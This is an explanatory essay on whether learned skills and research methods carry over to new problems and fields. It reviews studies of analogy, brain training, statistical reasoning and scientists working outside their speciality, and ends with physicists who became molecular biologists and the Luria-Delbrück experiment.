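Comparing two stories helps people apply their shared solution to a new problem, though the benefit is fragile. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, had students read about the general and about a fire chief whose helpers surround a fire and all throw their buckets of water at once. Some students also wrote down how the two stories were alike. In a second experiment, students read a similar pair of stories, then saw the tumour problem either after spending 30 minutes on an unrelated questionnaire or a week later in a different room.

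| What students did first | Solved without a hint | Solved by the end, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised one story and two unrelated ones | 20% | 92% (a separate group, given the hint at once) |
| Memorised one story only | 41% | 76% |
| Compared two stories, then tried the problem immediately | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two stories, then did something else for 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories, then waited a week | 7% | 47% |

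After half an hour on something else, the success rate without a hint fell to about what it would have been with no story. Most of these students had not forgotten the stories, since 71% solved the problem once they had the hint. After a week, forgetting also hurt performance.

People are much more likely to recall a solution if the new problem looks like the old one. For example, a problem about lasers looks far more like one about X-rays than a problem about armies does. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem, in which doctors aim several weak X-rays at a tumour because a single strong one would damage healthy tissue. Three to seven days after the students had discussed it in class, they were asked how to repair the filament of an expensive sealed light bulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. With no hint, 81% suggested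 several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks.

Stating a general principle does surprisingly little to help people apply it to a new problem. Needham and Begg (1991) note that people in a 1983 study by Gick and Holyoak rarely used the solution from a story about attacking a fortress to solve a problem about treating a tumour unless prompted, even when the experimenter had explained the principle or drawn a diagram of it. Catrambone and Holyoak did get students to use the solution a week later in a different setting, but this took three stories, detailed questions about the features that mattered, and a new version of the tumour problem that emphasised what it shared with the stories.

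Knowledge can be tied to its setting even after years of use. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, 2025). Nearly all could do complicated sums in their heads while selling, but they could not solve equally hard or easier problems written in the abstract form that schools use. Children from nearby schools who had no market experience showed the opposite pattern. Only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

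Someone who fails to apply a method in a new field may not know the method, or may know it but not think to use it. In the second case, a brief reminder from a colleague can be enough.

### Experts and the principles of their own field

Working scientists seem to make useful connections more often than students in laboratory studies do. *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices* (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this is because experts organize their knowledge by the principles of their field, so a new case reminds them of old cases with the same cause.

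To test this, researchers asked people to complete the sentence "A balloon floating is like ___ because ___." A helium balloon floats because it is less dense than the air around it. Differences in density also explain much of how the Earth's crust moves, so geoscientists often think about them. An answer such as "oil rising above water" has the same cause as the balloon, while "flying a kite, because both are in the air" does not. A second sentence, about catching a cold, had nothing to do with geoscience. The researchers let some participants give any analogy and told others to look for a shared cause. The table shows how many people gave a balloon analogy based on density, or a cold analogy based on any shared cause.

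| Group | Balloon, free choice | Balloon, told to look for a cause | Cold, free choice | Cold, told to look for a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert geoscientists | 79% | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Less qualified geoscientists | 48% | 54% | 13% | 51% |
| Vision scientists | 4% | 71% | 18% | 86% |
| Non-scientists | 3% | 16% | 8% | 36% |

Nearly all the vision scientists had PhDs, and most evidently knew why balloons float, but only 1 of the 28 who had a free choice used that knowledge. The expert geoscientists used it without prompting. They were no better than anyone else at thinking of causes for a cold, so their advantage was specific to the principles they worked with.

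The comparison isn't perfectly clean. The geoscientists filled in their answers at a geoscience conference, which may have put geological ideas in their minds, whereas the vision scientists answered an online survey with slightly different instructions. The task also asked people for an analogy, which is easier than noticing one while stuck on a problem. Still, the gap between 4% and 71% is hard to attribute to such details. (The next section looks at how scientists perform on whole research problems from outside their field.)

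### Correlated abilities and trained transfer

Abilities in two subjects can correlate strongly even if training does not transfer between them at all. For example, people who are good at physics could also tend to be good at chemistry without training in physics making anyone better at chemistry.

A simple model shows how. Suppose that each person's score in a subject is the sum of a general ability, G, and a skill that is useful only in that subject:

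physics score = G + P

chemistry score = G + C

If G, P and C vary independently and by the same amount, physics and chemistry scores correlate at 0.5, because half the variation in each comes from G. If everyone then takes a physics course that adds 2 points to P, physics scores rise by 2 points, chemistry scores don't change, and the correlation stays at 0.5. An employer who needs chemists could sensibly hire people with high physics scores, but would gain nothing by sending its chemists on the physics course.

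Training can also make a correlation less useful for prediction. If G, P and C each have a variance of 1 and a random half of the people take the course, some high physics scores reflect the course instead of G, and the correlation falls to about 0.41. The same problem can arise with AI systems, since developers may train one model much harder than another for a particular test.

To establish transfer, researchers have to train some people, withhold the training from others, and test both groups on something else. Comparing chess players with other people is not enough.

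### Chess, music and brain training

Chess players score higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, and stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Musicians show a similar advantage. Some researchers inferred that chess and music lessons make children more intelligent. Others designed exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, hoping to improve reasoning in general.

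Sala and Gobet combined experiments on all three kinds of training in children and young adolescents. They measured the effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.34 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

The results of studies that taught children chess or music depended heavily on what the control group did. Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active control group start a different activity, such as sport or drama. With an active control group, researchers can separate the effect of chess or music from the excitement of starting something new and the expectation of improving.

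| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | no separate figure | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The music figures come from 118 separate results and the working-memory figures from 74. Working-memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tests by 0.44 with active control groups and 0.46 with passive ones. This improvement did not depend on the type of control group.

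Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined whole meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). They added video games, exercise games and studies of adults, for a total of 1,555 results from 21,968 people. The average effect on abilities unlike those trained was 0.12. It fell to 0.04 when they included only studies with active control groups, and to zero when they also corrected for publication bias, which arises when journals publish striking results and disappointing ones go unpublished.

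Publication bias is a serious concern in this field because the studies are so small. A typical group had about 20 people, but researchers would need about 175 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Small studies with significant results therefore tend to exaggerate the effect. To correct for this, Sala and colleagues plotted each study's result against its precision and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find.

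The figure of zero may not be exact. When the correction gave no clear sign of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever estimate was closest to zero, which makes an average of zero more likely. The uncorrected figure of 0.04 does not depend on this choice and is already too small to matter much in practice. The evidence on chess remains thin, because studies have compared only three groups of children with an active control group. The average effect for these groups was 0.05, but the margin of error extended to 0.25.

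In 2019, a group of 48 cognitive training researchers argued that programmes differ and may have different effects. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, replied that results can vary widely by chance alone. They cite a textbook example in which a computer generated 30 studies from a single true correlation of 0.33. The correlations in those studies ranged from −0.10 to 0.56 and seemed to show that the size of the organisation and the age of its workers mattered. In the combined analysis, the differences between types of training were no larger than chance would produce.

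The strongest challenge concerns music. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed Sala and Gobet's 2020 data, which covered 54 studies and 6,984 children. The average effect was 0.18, falling to 0.06 with active control groups. But Bigand and Tillmann noticed that some control groups had practised the skill being tested, for instance by taking lessons in distinguishing the sounds of words. If the music group did equally well on the test, the meta-analysis would count the zero difference as evidence that music had no effect.

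Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this kind, studies that had not tested the children beforehand, and seven results that had distorted the average. The average effect in the remaining studies was 0.23, and the type of control group no longer made a statistically significant difference.

Bigand and Tillmann's objection to the 21 comparisons is a good one. However, the figure of 0.23 still includes studies with passive control groups, where effects tend to be larger, and a difference can fail to reach significance because too few studies remain. Music lessons may therefore have a small benefit, but this is uncertain. Bigand and Tillmann also call the effect small, but think it worthwhile for an activity that is cheap and that children enjoy.

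Even if all these effects were zero, scientific training could still transfer. Most of the programmes lasted weeks or months, and they aimed to strengthen the mind in general, as schools once hoped Latin would, rather than to teach a method that people could deliberately apply elsewhere.

### Methods that do carry over

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes how researchers asked people with different amounts of education questions such as why a woman who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. First-year students almost always proposed a specific cause, such as a change of chef. Undergraduates who had taken a statistics course often suggested that she had been lucky the first time. Graduate students in psychology, who had typically taken two or three such courses, usually gave the statistical explanation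 that an outstanding meal is partly luck and the next one will probably be closer to the restaurant's average.

People who choose to study statistics may already be inclined to reason statistically, so stronger evidence comes from testing students before and after their training. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the start of their courses and again two years later. The questions were about everyday events and covered statistics, confounded variables, and the logic of "if" statements. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about statistics and confounded variables. Training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning about "if" statements. Training in chemistry did not improve any of the three kinds of reasoning.

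Lehman and colleagues attributed the result to the rules taught in each subject. Psychologists and doctors study people, who vary a great deal, so they have to learn how to tell a real effect from chance or from some other difference between groups. Chemists working with pure substances have much less need to. Difficulty alone cannot explain the result, because chemistry is no less demanding than psychology. Two years of training in a science therefore improved general reasoning only when it included the relevant rules. The students had chosen their own subjects, however, so other explanations are possible.

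In *Teaching reasoning*, Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) report that brief formal training may be enough to improve reasoning about everyday events. In one experiment, the researchers telephoned students for what appeared to be an opinion survey about sport. Students near the end of a statistics course gave more statistical explanations than students who had just begun it, although the call did not mention the course.

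Children can learn to avoid confounded variables by changing only one thing at a time in an experiment. In 1999 Zhe Chen and David Klahr had 87 children aged 7 to 10 design simple experiments with springs, ramps and sinking objects. They taught some of the children this rule with one set of equipment, then tested them with the other sets. These children designed many more fair experiments than before, while children who only answered questions about their own experiments did not improve. On a written test seven months later, with quite different problems, only the oldest of the trained children did better than untrained classmates. The children learned the rule easily but had more trouble recognising where it applied, as Gick and Holyoak's students had.

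Schooling also raises scores on intelligence tests. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data from more than 600,000 people. It used studies that could separate the effect of school from the tendency of more able people to stay in school longer. Some compared people before and after a country raised its school leaving age. Each extra year of education added about 1 to 5 IQ points.

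Sala and colleagues regard the gain from a year of schooling as modest for so much mental effort, and they doubt that a few weeks of brain training could achieve more. The gain is still larger than any effect they found after their corrections. It is less clear which abilities schooling improves. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied about 1,000 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and further tests at around 70. Those with more education did better on particular tests, but the results suggested that school had improved several specific skills and left general ability unchanged. If so, part of the gain is nearer transfer than it looks, because pupils practise many of the skills that the tests measure.

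Broad work experience may help in a similar way. Barnett and Koslowski (2002), in *Adaptive expertise*, gave business consultants, restaurant managers and undergraduates unfamiliar problems about running a restaurant. The consultants had no restaurant experience, but they did better than the managers and reasoned more from theory. Barnett and Koslowski attributed the difference to the kinds of work the two groups had done.

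However, these were business problems as well as restaurant problems, so the consultants were still working partly in their own field. An outsider with good general principles can beat an insider when the task depends on those principles, but we can infer little from this result about tasks that need the insider's practical skill, such as cooking.

### Learning the next subject faster

In most of the experiments so far, people had to solve a new problem without a chance to learn more first. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that such tests miss much of the benefit of earlier learning. Outside the laboratory, people who meet an unfamiliar problem can look things up, ask colleagues and try again. Bransford and Schwartz proposed also measuring "preparation for future learning", which is how well people learn something new when given the chance.

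In one example, college students and 11-year-olds had to plan how to protect bald eagles. Both groups produced poor plans, so on an ordinary test the college students' extra years of education would seem to have achieved nothing. But when both groups were asked what they would need to find out, the children mostly wanted to know about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students asked how eagles depend on their habitat, which would have led them to a better plan.

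Schwartz and Taylor Martin tested the idea more directly in 2004 with 14- and 15-year-olds who were learning statistics. Some tried to invent their own way of comparing results from different scales, such as a high-jump record and a long-jump record. Others learned a standard method and practised it. All of them then took a test with a hard problem near the end. For half of each group, an earlier page of the test included a worked example that could help. Without the example, the two groups did about equally well on the hard problem. With the example, the students who had tried to invent a method were about twice as likely to solve the problem. Their earlier work had prepared them to learn from the example, a benefit that a test without one would have missed.

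This fits with the older practice of measuring transfer by the learning time it saves. A physicist who moves into microbiology may do badly on a microbiology test in the first week and still become competent much faster than a school-leaver, because the physicist already knows how to read a paper, plan an experiment and analyse the results. But the studies of preparation for future learning mostly cover lessons that last hours or days, on closely related material. They do not show how much time training in one science saves someone who needs years to master another, or whether it saves any of the time needed to learn manual skills.

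## Do scientists reason well outside their own field?

Scientists have far more practice in research methods than the students in most transfer experiments. Psychologists have tested how much this practice helps outside a scientist's own field by giving the same problem to specialists in the subject, scientists from other fields and undergraduates. The scientists from other fields should do about as well as the specialists if research skill is general, but little better than the undergraduates if it depends on knowing the subject.

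Schunn and Anderson call the specialists domain experts and the scientists from other fields task experts. An ordinary comparison of experts with novices cannot separate knowledge of a subject from knowledge of how to do research, because the experts have both.

### Chemists and Soviet farming

Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop yields after several poor years. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other areas (such as Latin America), university chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

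As Schunn and Anderson recount, both groups of political scientists spent a lot of time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few broad solutions. The chemists and students spent little time on this and suggested many specific measures. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. On all of these measures, the chemists did no better than the students.

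This is weaker evidence against general research skill than it looks, because the students were studying Soviet policy and may have known more about the subject than the chemists did. A chemist who reasoned better but knew less could easily have given the same kind of answer as a student. The problem also called for a policy instead of an experiment, so the chemists had little chance to use the methods they knew best. And the study measured the form of people's answers, not whether their plans would have raised crop yields.

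### Psychologists and cola

Schraagen (1993), in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, had participants think aloud while they designed a study for a problem closer to ordinary research. In the problem, a cola manufacturer has received complaints about the taste of its drink and wants to know exactly what people taste when they drink it, compared with two other brands.

*How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990) is apparently an earlier report of the same experiment and gives figures for each group. The domain experts were four specialists in sensory psychology. The task experts were three researchers who had designed experiments in other areas for at least ten years.

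| Average per person | 9 undergraduates | 3 graduate students | 3 task experts | 4 domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the problem | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Designs proposed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Remarks about the problem before developing a design | 2.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Times they mentally ran through a design and stopped to correct it | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Both groups of experts worked in much the same order. They first made sure they understood the problem, then chose a general type of experiment, filled in the details and dealt with possible sources of error. The undergraduates moved between these steps almost at random. When the task experts did not know how to continue, they often imagined running the experiment step by step, which helped them notice flaws. The domain experts rarely needed to do this because they already knew suitable designs.

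One task expert had recently studied how drivers perceive highways. He realised that the statistical technique from that study could also show how people perceive soft drinks, and that he would need more than three drinks to use it. Gick and Holyoak's students seldom made this kind of connection without a hint. Many of the undergraduates given the soft drink problem thought instead of a television advertisement in which people chose their favourite cola, but which cola people prefer is a different question from what they taste.

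However, the task experts' designs were considerably worse than the domain experts'. According to Schunn and Anderson, they were perfectly logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. For instance, one task expert saw that the taste of one drink could affect the next, but didn't know whether people should eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral in between.

Two of the domain experts also doubted that the complaints were really about taste. One suggested that the ingredients might have changed, traces of detergent might have remained in the bottles, or the marketing might be poor. If the manufacturer only needed to rinse its bottles properly, even a well-designed taste test could waste money.

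The task experts in this experiment were still working within psychology. *How do experts solve unfamiliar problems* (Schraagen, 1989) describes a small pilot study that included a physicist with at least ten years' experience of designing experiments. Schraagen gave people a similar cola problem and counted how many of 71 relevant points they mentioned. The physicist mentioned 15, the other four experienced researchers between 12 and 24, and the six novices between 5 and 12. The study included only one physicist, and people got credit for raising a point whether or not their design would have worked. Still, he did much better relative to the novices than Voss and colleagues' chemists did relative to the students, perhaps because his problem called for an experiment.

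### Memory researchers and the spacing effect

Schraagen's participants never found out whether their designs would work. Scientists usually draw on the results of one experiment to design the next, so Schunn and Anderson built a simulated laboratory in which people could do this. Their domain experts were four psychology professors who studied memory, and their task experts were six from social and developmental psychology. They also tested 30 undergraduates from a range of subjects, divided by their mathematics scores on the SAT, a US university entrance test. The 14 students with higher scores averaged 728 out of 800, and the other 16 averaged 586.

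The problem was to explain the spacing effect. People remember material better if they spread their study over time, so three sessions of 20 minutes usually work better than a single hour. Participants read about two possible explanations:

- The shifting context theory holds that people associate a memory with the context in which they studied, such as the room or their mood. Contexts change over time, so spaced sessions create associations with more varied contexts, and one of these is more likely to match the context of the test.
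- The frequency regularity theory holds that the mind estimates how long it will need a piece of information from how far apart its earlier appearances were. People therefore forget information more slowly if they met it at long intervals.

Participants then designed imaginary experiments in which people studied lists of words. Participants could control six variables: the number of study sessions, the time between sessions, whether the context changed between sessions, the delay before the test, the type of test, and whether the test context matched the study context. For each variable, they either chose one value or compared two or three. They predicted the average score in every condition, saw the results, and then designed another experiment. They could continue for up to 40 minutes.

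The simulated results counted strongly against the shifting context theory. If that theory were right, studying in several rooms should have affected memory, but the simulation showed no effect. The results mostly fitted the frequency regularity theory.

To classify the skills, Schunn and Anderson wrote each one as a rule. They called a skill specific if its rule depended on knowledge of memory research, and general if it seemed useful in other sciences too. Several of the general skills concern interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, spacing might matter more if the test comes after a long delay.

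| Skill | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design experiments to test the theories | General | All experts mentioned the theories while designing experiments, against 64% of higher-scoring and 6% of lower-scoring students |
| Keep experiments simple | General | Task experts ran the simplest experiments |
| Choose sensible values for variables | General | Experts never broke three rules of thumb; average rates of violation were 38% for higher-scoring and 33% for lower-scoring students |
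| Keep other settings the same between experiments | General | Only lower-scoring students did clearly worse |
| Predict the broad pattern of an interaction, not exact numbers | General | Experts did this more often than students |
| Relate results to the theories | General | All experts did so at some point, but some students never did |
| Support conclusions with evidence | General | No expert judged a theory on opinion alone, but 39% of higher-scoring and 33% of lower-scoring students did |
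| Recognise the effect of a single variable | General | Domain experts were right 94% of the time, task experts 82%, and students 78% and 73%; the differences were not significant |
| Recognise interactions | General | Both expert groups did equally well and better than students |
| Ignore small random variations | General | Experts almost never mistook them for real interactions, but students often did |
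| Know which variables are likely to interact | Specific | Domain experts varied the type of test more often than task experts |
| Choose values suited to this problem | Specific | Domain experts always did, while the other groups often did not |
| Avoid conditions so easy or hard that all scores are alike | Specific | No domain expert ran such an experiment, against 17% of task experts and 14% and 25% of students; the differences were not significant |

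When Schunn and Anderson combined the scores, the two expert groups did equally well on general skills and far better than the students. On specific skills, the task experts were no better than the students.

The missing skills affected the outcome. All four domain experts concluded that the shifting context theory was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did. Many of the task experts failed to reach the right conclusion even though they had nearly all the general skills on the list.

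A gap in knowledge could lead an otherwise careful scientist to miss something. Memory researchers know that results often depend on whether a test asks people to recall words deliberately or measures memory indirectly. In the simulation, spacing made no difference on an indirect test in which people completed words from their first few letters, and the frequency regularity theory couldn't explain this. A scientist who didn't know that the type of test mattered would have had little reason to vary it, and so would not have discovered the problem.

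Domain experts also ran fewer and more complex experiments than task experts, averaging 2.8 experiments compared with 4.8 in about the same time. Keeping experiments simple is good general advice, but specialists may know enough to handle complex ones. The students often ran complex experiments too, but could not interpret the results.

### How strong is the evidence?

The biggest weakness of Schunn and Anderson's study is that it included only ten experts. Schunn and Anderson used Fisher's exact test for yes-or-no results. If all four domain experts had a certain skill but only three of the six task experts did, this test would give a 20% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. Researchers normally require a probability below 5%, so they would not count the difference as significant. The study could therefore have missed fairly large differences between the two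 groups.

They tried to reduce this problem by also reporting differences with a probability below 20%. This made sense for showing that the two groups had the same general skills, because it made any difference easier to detect. But it made false positives more likely when they compared specific skills. The combined difference in specific skills met the usual 5% standard, so it is more convincing than some of the individual results.

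The task experts probably looked better in this study than they would in ordinary research. Schunn and Anderson deliberately chose a question that undergraduates could understand without technical language. The computer supplied two theories and a list of variables, which scientists would normally have to find or work out for themselves. Schunn and Anderson acknowledge that their task did not test knowledge of earlier theories and experiments, which experts probably need.

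The task experts were still psychologists, so they were working closer to their own field than a chemist would have been. As Schunn and Anderson argue, memory researchers and social psychologists have different theories, journals and conferences, and many different methods. But they share some methods of data analysis, and both are used to experiments that compare groups of people.

The experts may have learned their general skills through research, or they may simply have been cleverer than the students. Students with higher mathematics scores did only slightly better on general skills than those with lower scores, which suggests that ability was not the main reason for the experts' advantage. However, all the students had scored above the US median, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with a wider range of ability.

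Coursework alone does not seem to explain the difference. Schunn and Anderson's *Acquiring Expertise in Science* compared 22 psychology students who had not yet taken a research methods course with 41 who had just finished one. Those who had taken a course did only modestly better, even on the most basic skills. The courses did not explicitly cover many of the skills, so the professors may have picked them up over years of doing research.

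### Biologists and psychologists exchange problems

A later experiment used fields that were further apart. In *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, Harrison and Schunn (2004) point out that the task experts in the earlier studies may have done well because the problems were similar enough to their own work to remind them of the right methods. Harrison and Schunn tested 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology (the study of people at work) and 33 undergraduates.

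Every participant investigated two problems with the same underlying structure by running simulated experiments. One problem was how six properties of water, such as temperature and acidity, affected the growth of bacteria that cause sores on fish. The other was how managers' characteristics, such as technical skill, affected how objectively they appraised their employees.

This design is better than comparing one group of specialists with another. Each graduate student worked both inside and outside their own field, so differences in ability between people cannot explain a difference between the same student's two scores.

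Harrison and Schunn found no significant advantage for graduate students working in their own field. Whether inside or outside it, the students explored the possible values of each variable equally widely, took notes of similar length and drew about equally accurate conclusions. They changed an average of 1.23 variables from one experiment to the next in both fields, while the undergraduates changed 1.42. Changing only one is best here because it avoids confounding, so by this measure psychologists working on bacteria still did better than undergraduates.

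The graduate students' conclusions were nevertheless fairly poor in both fields, and the problems gave them little reason to use specialist knowledge. A methodical person could vary each property in turn and record what happened without knowing any biology. Harrison and Schunn had reversed the expected effect of one variable in each problem, so accurate knowledge of the field could mislead them. They expected this variable to produce a larger gap between insiders and outsiders if established experts took part. The experiment is good evidence that methods of controlled comparison carry over between fields, but it could not show how much worse outsiders do on problems that require detailed knowledge.

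Participants in all of these experiments were also told that they had a research problem to solve. The studies of analogy showed that people often fail to use a method because they do not realise that it applies, so asking a biologist to design an experiment already gives them a substantial hint.

### Inside working laboratories

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing molecular biology laboratories. He recorded their regular meetings, where researchers presented recent results and argued about what to do next. The scientists frequently used analogies to solve problems, but nearly all of them came from biology, often from experiments on the same or a similar organism. The geoscientists' advantage in drawing analogies was also limited to their own field.

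Dunbar also found that unexpected results were common and that scientists paid close attention to them. In Harrison and Schunn's study, one variable in each problem produced extreme results over a fifth of its range, but the graduate students did not investigate that part more thoroughly. Harrison and Schunn think their result probably differed from Dunbar's because they tested graduate students instead of established researchers. Another possible reason is that people care more about an odd result when it affects their own work.

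One of Dunbar's best-known observations suggests that outsiders can be useful in a group. Two laboratories had the same problem with proteins sticking to a filter. In one, researchers with similar backgrounds tried possible remedies by experiment. In the other, researchers with more varied backgrounds found a solution by discussing similar problems they had met elsewhere. This is a single comparison, and the laboratories may have differed in other ways. But a group can cover several specialities even if no member can work well in all of them.

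Scientists in real laboratories also face constraints that the simulations left out. In *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, Baker and Dunbar (1996) identified four things scientists consider when they design an experiment: whether its logic is sound, whether it is likely to work, whether the benefits justify the costs, and whether other scientists will accept the results. The constant risk of error influenced many of the scientists' decisions.

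In the simulated laboratories, every experiment worked and took only a few minutes, so participants could concentrate on the logic of their experiments, where general skills are most useful. Judging whether an experiment will work usually requires experience with the particular materials and equipment. Schraagen's task experts had trouble with this kind of judgement even on paper.

### Which skills carried over?

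The skills that give an experiment its logical structure carried over best. Scientists outside their own area still broke a problem into manageable steps, designed experiments to test theories, made fair comparisons and based their conclusions on evidence. They were much less able to judge which variables mattered, which values to choose, whether a procedure would work, and whether they were investigating the right question. Schraagen similarly concluded that experts facing an unfamiliar problem keep the form of their reasoning, but its content suffers.

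The evidence for this division is reasonably consistent, but it comes mostly from psychologists and from problems that took less than an hour. Voss and colleagues' results with chemists suggest that even the form of good reasoning may not transfer to problems very different from a scientist's usual work.

Schunn and Anderson thought their results were encouraging for AI. If many research skills are general, they argued, a fairly general computer program could automate significant parts of scientific reasoning. This seems right for the skills they measured. But a program with only those skills would presumably share the task experts' weaknesses, and might design a well-controlled experiment that fails for a reason a specialist would have foreseen.

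Some gaps in a scientist's knowledge are much easier to fill than others. A colleague could tell a psychologist in a few minutes what people should eat between two drinks in a taste test. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, a conference paper on how psychologists design and interpret experiments, reports that people can acquire some specific skills with very little experience in the field. But learning to recognise that a cell culture is unhealthy, or that an instrument is giving false readings, may take months of practice.

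## What happens when scientists change fields?

Scientists who change fields permanently have years to fill the gaps in their knowledge, while the professors in Schunn and Anderson's study had 40 minutes. The most famous scientists to do this are the physicists who helped found molecular biology, the study of how molecules carry out heredity and other processes of life. People often cite their success as evidence that a brilliant scientist can master any science.

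### Physicists who became biologists

In 1932 the German physicist Max Delbrück heard Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum mechanics, suggest in a lecture that ideas from the new physics might also apply to life. Delbrück soon started a job in Berlin advising the physicist Lise Meitner on theory, but he spent much of his time discussing genes with a group of physicists and biologists who met at his mother's house. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn the genetics of fruit flies.

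As Delbrück recalled in *How It Was*, he tried to read the papers a colleague gave him and failed. The terminology alone would have taken him weeks to learn. Then he heard that another Caltech researcher, Emory Ellis, was working on bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis had also started with no knowledge of microbiology. He got some bacteria from a friend at another university and a phage from Los Angeles sewage, and taught himself to grow them with an autoclave, an oven and a few dozen dishes and pipettes. When he spread phages over a layer of bacteria, each one made a visible hole by the next morning, so he could count them by eye. Delbrück joined him, and they soon found things other researchers did not know.

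The same man struggled in fruit-fly genetics, which had been developing its own language and methods for about 30 years. He quickly became useful in Ellis's kind of phage research, which had little literature to catch up on and suited someone who liked to count and calculate.

Leo Szilard, who had designed the first nuclear reactor with Enrico Fermi, turned to biology at the age of 48. He writes in *Collected Works of Leo Szilard* that he and Aaron Novick, a physical chemist he knew from the wartime uranium project, trained in summer courses, including one that Delbrück had started. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Leo Szilard* (2024), biology suited him because its equipment was simple and the subject was relatively unsophisticated. He continued to invent, and with Novick he developed the chemostat, a vessel that keeps bacteria growing at a constant rate by adding fresh nutrients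 as fast as it removes the old culture. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted by Lanouette, remembered it as an ingenious and powerful tool.

Francis Crick left physics in 1947 and spent nearly two years studying the material inside cells before joining a Cambridge group that used X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. There he met James Watson, an American biologist, and in 1953 they proposed the double-helix structure of DNA. Crick compared the change of subject to being born again. His *Looking at the world in a different way* explains that evolution produces molecular mechanisms quite unlike anything in stars or rocks, so a physicist has to stop expecting simple laws. An encyclopaedia article, *Francis Crick*, reports that he most valued a kind of hubris he had gained from physics. Because physics had already succeeded, he saw no reason why biology should not make equally great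 advances.

Seymour Benzer worked on semiconductors before he took the phage course in 1948. He then spent about four years in other people's laboratories, including Delbrück's. Later, he crossed phages that had different mutations and looked for the very rare offspring that had neither mutation. He showed that a single gene has many parts that can mutate separately.

Walter Gilbert was teaching theoretical physics at Harvard in 1960 when James Watson drew him into experiments on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. Six years later, he and the biochemist Benno Müller-Hill isolated a protein that switches genes off. He later shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA.

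| Physicist | What he brought | Who taught him biology | Time from the move to a major result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delbrück | Mathematical theory | Ellis, then his collaborator Salvador Luria | 6 years (1937–1943) |
| Szilard | Invention of apparatus | Instructors on two summer courses | About 4 years (1946–1950) |
| Crick | Mathematics and confidence | Cell biologists, protein crystallographers and Watson | 6 years (1947–1953) |
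| Benzer | Precise measurement | The phage course, then several host laboratories | About 7 years (1948–1955) |
| Gilbert | Mathematical theory | Watson and his colleagues | 6 years (1960–1966) |

These periods are longer than each man needed to become competent. Within two years, for example, Delbrück and Ellis had published useful work on how phages multiply. But the periods are long enough for a physicist to have done the equivalent of a second doctorate. All five also learned laboratory methods from people already using them, not just from books.

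### The Luria-Delbrück experiment

Delbrück's best-known work, with Salvador Luria, was on how bacteria become resistant to phages. When phages are added to a cloudy culture of bacteria, they kill most of the bacteria and the culture clears within hours. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and their descendants are resistant. Biologists had two explanations. Contact with the virus might make a few bacteria resistant, or random mutations might have made a few resistant before the virus arrived.

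It was hard to tell which explanation was right, because the only way to test a bacterium for resistance was to expose it to the virus. When Luria measured the proportion of resistant bacteria, his results varied wildly from day to day. According to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, he then saw a colleague hit the jackpot on a slot machine and realised that the variation itself could show which explanation was right.

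If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving. Similar cultures should then contain similar numbers of survivors. These numbers would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events, so their variance would equal their mean.

If mutations happen at random while a culture is growing, early mutations should produce many more resistant bacteria than late ones. A bacterium that mutates eight doublings before the end of growth will have 2⁸, or 256, resistant descendants, while one that mutates one doubling before the end will have 2. Most cultures should therefore contain few or no resistant bacteria, an occasional culture should contain a very large number, and the variance in that number across cultures should be far larger than the mean.

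Delbrück worked out the mathematics and Luria did the experiments, according to a footnote in their paper, *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943). Luria first took ten samples from one culture to check that his counting method was reliable. The samples averaged 16.7 resistant bacteria with a variance of 15, close to what a Poisson distribution predicts. When he sampled ten separate cultures, the average was 26.2 and the variance was 2,178. In another experiment with 87 small cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria and 17 had just one, but four had more than 200. The resistant bacteria had evidently mutated before they were exposed to the virus.

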